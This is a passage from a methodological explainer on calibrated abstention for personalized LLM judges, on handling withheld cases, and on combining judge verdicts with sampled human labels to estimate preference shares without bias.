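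The guarantee also covers only cases like those in the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on answers from different chatbots than those that produced the calibration answers, and it still reached its target more than 90% of the time. That is reassuring for evaluating new chatbots, but it doesn't show what happens with new kinds of users. For example, a threshold calibrated on American survey respondents may fail in another country.

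No one has shown that any of these guarantees holds for a judge with a persona. Some of the labels that Jung and colleagues used were single votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, but the judge received no information about those visitors. The procedure could be applied unchanged to a personalized judge, given a calibration set with personas and first-person labels.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure to choices among 5 to 20 answers, where confidence predicts agreement less reliably. The method first makes a shortlist that contains the preferred answer with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. It then either picks an answer from the shortlist, with an error rate of at most *ε*, or abstains. The overall guarantee is (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), so setting both limits to 10% gives 81%. The guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is less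 likely to miss the preferred answer when the judge is more confident, which held approximately in the paper's tests. A version of the method could suit PRISM, where participants compared up to four replies.

### What to do with the withheld cases

**Asking the person** is the only option that produces a first-person label. The digital-twin system for crowd workers did this. Asking is feasible in a live product or survey, but not with an old dataset whose participants are no longer available.

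**Collecting more of the person's history** may help, since past choices improved the judges in the PERSONAJUDGE study, especially when annotators explained their reasons. But eight explained examples would take roughly 40 minutes, at about five minutes each, and in that time the person could judge about 40 of the withheld cases directly, at a minute each. Collecting history therefore makes sense only if the judge will make many predictions about the same person. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on withheld cases alone.

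**Asking other people** to judge the withheld cases would probably achieve little, based on the 300 OpinionQA cases that have human guesses. GPT-4o would have withheld 252 of these cases, and it got 149 of those right (59%). The human majority was right on 190 of all 300, so it got between 142 and 190 of the withheld cases right (56% to 75%). If the majority did as well as GPT-4o on the 48 cases where GPT-4o was confident, the majority got 152 of the withheld cases right, only three more than GPT-4o. People who know the user might do better than strangers, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

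**One option is to pass withheld cases to a stronger judge.** Jung and colleagues start with a cheap model and use a more expensive one only if the cheap model isn't confident enough. With a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena, their system kept 63% of the cases, and GPT-4 judged only 17.5% of those. This works when the first judge is weak, but if the profile doesn't contain the answer, a stronger model has no additional information to use.

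**Withheld cases can be judged again with retrieved evidence.** When the judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is uncertain about a factual answer, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt, and asks again. It keeps the new verdict only if the judge's uncertainty is below a second threshold. With an error limit of 20%, this raised one small judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on a set of questions people had typed into Google. The second threshold is necessary because the search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

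Using two thresholds makes the guarantee harder to achieve, because the system searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage, which again raises the chance that a pair passes by luck. A strict correction divides *δ* by the number of pairs. The main results do not include this correction, but their observed error rates stayed within the limits.

Web search seldom reveals what a private person likes, so a personalized judge could instead search the user's past conversations or ratings on the same topic. This could help when the relevant facts exist but were left out of the profile, and it would need the user's consent.

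The table summarizes what researchers appear to have tried so far.

| Option | When it could help | Tried with information about individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | The person is available | Yes, with crowd workers |
| Collect more history | Many predictions about the same person | On all cases, but not specifically on withheld ones |
| Ask other people | They know something the profile omits | Yes, with strangers who saw only the profile |
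| Use a stronger judge | The first judge is weak | No |
| Retrieve evidence | The facts exist but are not in the prompt | No |

### Combining the judge's verdicts with people's answers

A researcher can find out which of two systems users prefer without getting every case right. Only the overall share has to be accurate, and it can be estimated with answers from some of the users. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that collects most of the human labels where the model is likely to be wrong, then corrects for this uneven sampling.

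For the share of users who prefer system X, the estimate is

share = (1/*N*) × Σ [*λĤ*ᵢ + (*H*ᵢ − *λĤ*ᵢ) × *ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ].

*Ĥ*ᵢ is 1 if the judge predicts that user *i* prefers X and 0 otherwise, and *H*ᵢ is the user's answer, coded the same way. *π*ᵢ is the probability that the researcher asks user *i*, and *ξ*ᵢ is 1 if the researcher asks and 0 otherwise. *λ* ranges from 0, which ignores the judge, to 1, which uses its verdicts in full.

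Dividing by *π*ᵢ removes the bias. If the researcher asks a certain kind of user one time in five, each answer counts five times, to also represent the four similar users who weren't asked. On average, *ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ equals 1, so the judge's verdicts cancel out of the formula and only the users' preferences remain. This holds even if the judge is often wrong or its confidence is uninformative.

In the earlier comparison of systems X and Y, 43% of the 1,000 users preferred X, but X won 62% of the judge's confident verdicts. Suppose the researcher can ask 200 of these users. The most efficient *π*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, which here equals the error rate. The judge is wrong 10% of the time when confident and 30% of the time otherwise, so the researcher should ask the second group √3 ≈ 1.7 times as often, or 12% of the users in confident cases and 21% of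 the others. The table shows the average result with *λ* = 1.

| Cases | Users | Users asked | Verdicts for X | Average correction | Estimate for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 120 | 15 | 74 | +4 | 78 |
| Remaining | 880 | 185 | 405 | −53 | 352 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 479 | −49 | 430 |

The estimate is 430 out of 1,000, which is the true share. Any one sample of 200 users would miss it by a few points in either direction, but the error would no longer favour X. The researcher must also ask some of the users the judge is confident about. If *π*ᵢ were zero for them, nothing would correct the judge's mistakes in those cases.

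How much the judge adds depends on its accuracy. In this example, the judge is right 72% of the time. Asking 200 users at random and choosing the best *λ* (about 0.44) would make the estimate about as precise as asking 240 users without a judge, so the judge saves only a little work.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on the politeness of online requests, the stance of headlines on global warming, and the political leaning of news articles. GPT-4o labeled each text and, in a second step, gave the probability that the label was correct. They used the human labels to learn how often GPT-4o was wrong at each level of confidence, so the method includes its own recalibration.

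With 500 human labels, the method was as precise as using 30% to 319% more human labels without the model. A simpler version, which chose at random which cases to label, ranged from 17% worse to 61% better than human labels alone. It also fixed *λ* at 1, so the difference between the two versions doesn't come entirely from choosing uncertain cases.

Relying on GPT-4o alone was much worse. Its 90% confidence intervals contained the true value in 0% to 90% of trials, depending on the quantity. On the global warming task, it got the direction of an effect wrong, even though its agreement with human labels was higher there than on the other two tasks. High agreement on individual cases therefore does not guarantee a correct conclusion about the whole set.

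No published study appears to have used this method with personas. The main obstacle is that the researcher must control who answers. If users who dislike both systems ignore the request, the estimate will be biased again. Replacing users' answers with annotators' guesses would only give an unbiased estimate of what annotators guess. A first test could hide most of the ratings in PRISM, which has them for every participant, and check whether the method recovers the true share.

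### What to report

A report that uses only confident verdicts should include at least four figures. The table shows which of them are available for GPT-4o on PRISM.

| Figure | GPT-4o on PRISM, threshold of 80 |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 12% (120 of 991) |
| Selective accuracy | 90% (108 of 120), with a 95% interval of 83% to 94% |
| Accuracy without a persona on the same cases | Not reported (68.5% on all cases) |
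| Coverage by group | Not reported |

Accuracy without a persona shows whether the judge needed the profile, and coverage by group shows whose preferences the result represents. Figures for individual groups need large samples. If the judge keeps 6 of 50 cases from one group, its true coverage for that group could be from about 6% to 24%.

The report should also explain how the researchers chose the threshold and whether they chose it before seeing the results. If it compares two systems, it should give the outcome for all verdicts next to the outcome for confident ones, because a large difference may mean that selecting the confident verdicts skewed the comparison.

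When a judge abstains, it gives no verdict to score, so nobody can tell whether it was right to abstain. Zong and colleagues therefore ask the model for its best guess after each abstention. Using these guesses, they found that GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its correct ones.
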